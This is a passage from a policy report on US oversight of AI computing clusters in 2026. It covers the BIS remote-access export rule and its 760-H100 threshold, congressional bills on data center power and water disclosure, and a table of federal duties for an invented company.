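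In the meantime, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened some controls. In January 2026 it began considering exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* requires applicants to list remote users in certain countries, which gives BIS some information about tenants. In July BIS announced that the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies could receive advanced chips without a license, so it will probably get fewer applications from which it could learn about clusters there.

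The most important change took effect on November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent them in a third country, the gap that Egan and Heim had described three years earlier. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, and the new rule narrows that position.

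The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's export-control score of speed (in trillions of operations per second) times bits per number:

H100 score ≈ 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

This score avoids the number-format problem that made the 2023 threshold hard to apply. The new rule also treats distant sites differently. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the total covers "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole.

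| | 2023 order, cluster reports | November 2026 export rule |
|---|---|---|
| What counts toward the threshold | the cluster's maximum speed | computing power supplied to companies from the listed countries |
| Threshold in H100s | 25,000 to 101,000, depending on the count | about 760 |
| Several sites | always separate | together if linked |
| Duty | report | get a license |

The definition of linked sites is vague and might cover most of a large cloud company's network. This matters less than it would have for the cluster reports, because only chips serving certain customers count toward the threshold. A company with a million chips worldwide and one small Chinese customer stays below it.

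The low number also means the rule covers tenants who would never have triggered the cloud-customer proposal. A customer renting 760 H100s at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

Part of the new rule resembles the old cluster reports. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks the risk of smuggling is higher than normal. An exporter doesn't need one if the chips are for a company headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports with BIS. An American company's new cluster in Malaysia can therefore lead to a report to the government, even though a much larger one in Ohio doesn't.

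The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. The rule's stated purpose is to stop foreign companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips. It isn't meant to measure how much computing power American industry has, which was the stated purpose of the 2024 proposal.

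### Bills that count megawatts

The proposals in Congress closest to a reporting requirement for large computing clusters come from the debate over electricity and water use. They would cover many of the same data centers, but for different reasons.

Representative Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Data Center Oversight Act on October 29, 2026. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) reported that operators would have to disclose their ownership, their energy and water use, and any costs that utilities could pass on to other customers. They would also have to disclose secrecy agreements with public officials and whether the site is within 1,000 feet of a school, hospital, home or national park. The Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistics agency, would publish the results, including for planned data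 centers. The maximum fine would be $1 million a day, a hundred times the Defense Production Act's maximum for refusing to answer a survey.

Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act in June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the bill covers any facility or "connected group" of facilities that contains AI equipment and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 megawatts. Operators would have to report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. A 2024 Senate version would have set up only a voluntary system. The new bill, which has a Senate companion from Ed Markey, sets no dollar amount for penalties and provides no extra money for the agency.

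| | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposed rule | 10^20 OP/s, network over 300 Gbit/s | acquisitions and plans, then answers to BIS's questions | BIS, quarterly | no |
| Data Center Oversight Act | large data centers, existing or planned | ownership, energy, water, costs to utility customers | Energy Information Administration | yes |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act | AI facilities above 50 megawatts | environmental impacts | Environmental Protection Agency, yearly | yes, except confidential business information |

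Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless they pass first. Democrats will then control the House, and Barragán sits on one of the committees that would consider a new version. But even a bill with broad support in the House can stall in the Senate. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which covers who pays for grid upgrades for data centers, and Senate Democrats later blocked it.

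A mandatory energy survey also has legal risks. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration began an emergency survey of electricity use by cryptocurrency miners. A mining company and a Texas trade group sued, arguing that the agency had misused the emergency process for approving federal questionnaires. After a judge temporarily blocked the survey, the agency dropped it and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. BIS's plan to reuse a general clearance for the AI reports might have invited a similar argument.

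### What power shows and what it doesn't

Suppose Larkspur, the invented company with 110,000 H100s in Ohio, had to report its electricity use. At the efficiency of 2024 hardware, its machines would need about 153 megawatts before cooling. The reported figure would be hard to fake because utility meters record the total. The requirement would also cover a cluster inside an ordinary-looking building, which researchers using satellite images could miss.

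An outsider couldn't reliably convert that figure into computing power. If the site contained Nvidia's newer B300 chips instead, 153 megawatts would support the equivalent of about 174,000 H100s, and if it contained only ordinary web servers, there would be no AI cluster. A power report also doesn't show whether a fast network connects the machines, so the site could be one large training cluster or hundreds of small groups of machines answering questions from the public.

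Energy use over a whole year can indicate how much the chips ran. Larkspur's machines would use about 1.3 million megawatt-hours if they ran at full power all year. Reported use of half that would suggest that many of the chips had been idle or had arrived partway through the year. A computing-based report would list the same maximum speed whether Larkspur's chips were busy or switched off.

The two kinds of threshold also diverge over time. A cluster at the 2023 order's threshold, counted at 8 bits, needed about 70 megawatts when built from H100s. With B300s it needs about 44, or roughly 50 with cooling, so the Barragán-Beyer bill's 50-megawatt threshold would currently cover almost the same clusters. As chips become more efficient, a cluster of that speed will fall below 50 megawatts, and the bill would no longer require it to be reported. A fixed threshold in operations per second would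 instead cover more clusters as chips get faster.

Power is therefore a poor trigger for rules about what a company could train, though it works well for rules about the grid. The ownership disclosure in Vindman's bill may be the most useful item for AI oversight in either bill, because the 2023 order didn't explicitly require cluster reports to identify the owner. The disclosure still wouldn't reveal who is renting the chips.

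### AI safety bills and the voluntary framework

The main AI safety bills of 2026 have focused on models and their developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft Great American AI Act the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Cluster reporting doesn't appear to have been prominent in the debate over the draft. Obernolte would be unlikely to champion reports under the Defense Production Act, since he questioned Raimondo in 2024 about using that law.

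Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026. As the magazine *Reason* described it that November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. That description doesn't include a register of clusters, but the department would probably need something like one, because it would have trouble enforcing a pause without knowing where the large clusters were.

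The executive branch has meanwhile relied on voluntary arrangements. Trump signed an order on AI security on June 2, 2026, and by August 1 the White House had finished a framework under which companies can submit advanced models for review before release. According to Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), officials declined to disclose the framework's contents or which companies had agreed to take part. The framework might include questions about the hardware behind a model, but nothing public suggests that it covers cluster owners who don't develop models.

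The government has also shown that it can restrict access to a model without a reporting system. On June 12, Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to two of its models within ninety minutes, citing export-control powers, and it lifted the restrictions on June 30. To issue an order like that, the government needs to know which company offers the model, but not where the company's chips are. The chips' location would matter more if the government wanted to stop a training run before there was a model to suspend.

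### Duties in force in December 2026

What a company has to do now depends mostly on where its chips are and who rents them. These are the federal duties that would apply to Larkspur in several cases, assuming it is an American company and has no other export-control problem:

| What Larkspur does | Federal duty |
|---|---|
| Runs 110,000 H100s in Ohio | none to report the cluster |
| Rents 10,000 of them to a Chinese company, with the chips staying in Ohio | apparently none under the November rule, which covers overseas data centers |
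| Ships 5,000 H100s to its own new data center in Malaysia | no license under the five-country rule if the exporter files the required reports |
| Rents 500 of the Malaysian chips to a Chinese company | none under the November rule, because this is below the threshold |
| Rents 1,000 of the Malaysian chips to a Chinese company | a license, even if Larkspur had no such customer when it shipped the chips |

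In the second case, the Chinese customer gets ten times as much computing power as in the last one, but Larkspur has no general duty to tell the government that the customer exists. The cloud-customer proposal might have required Larkspur to report the customer if it trained a large enough model. BIS's 2025 warning still applies if Larkspur knows that the customer is training models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

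The last case has an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online store. Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how linked sites are added up.
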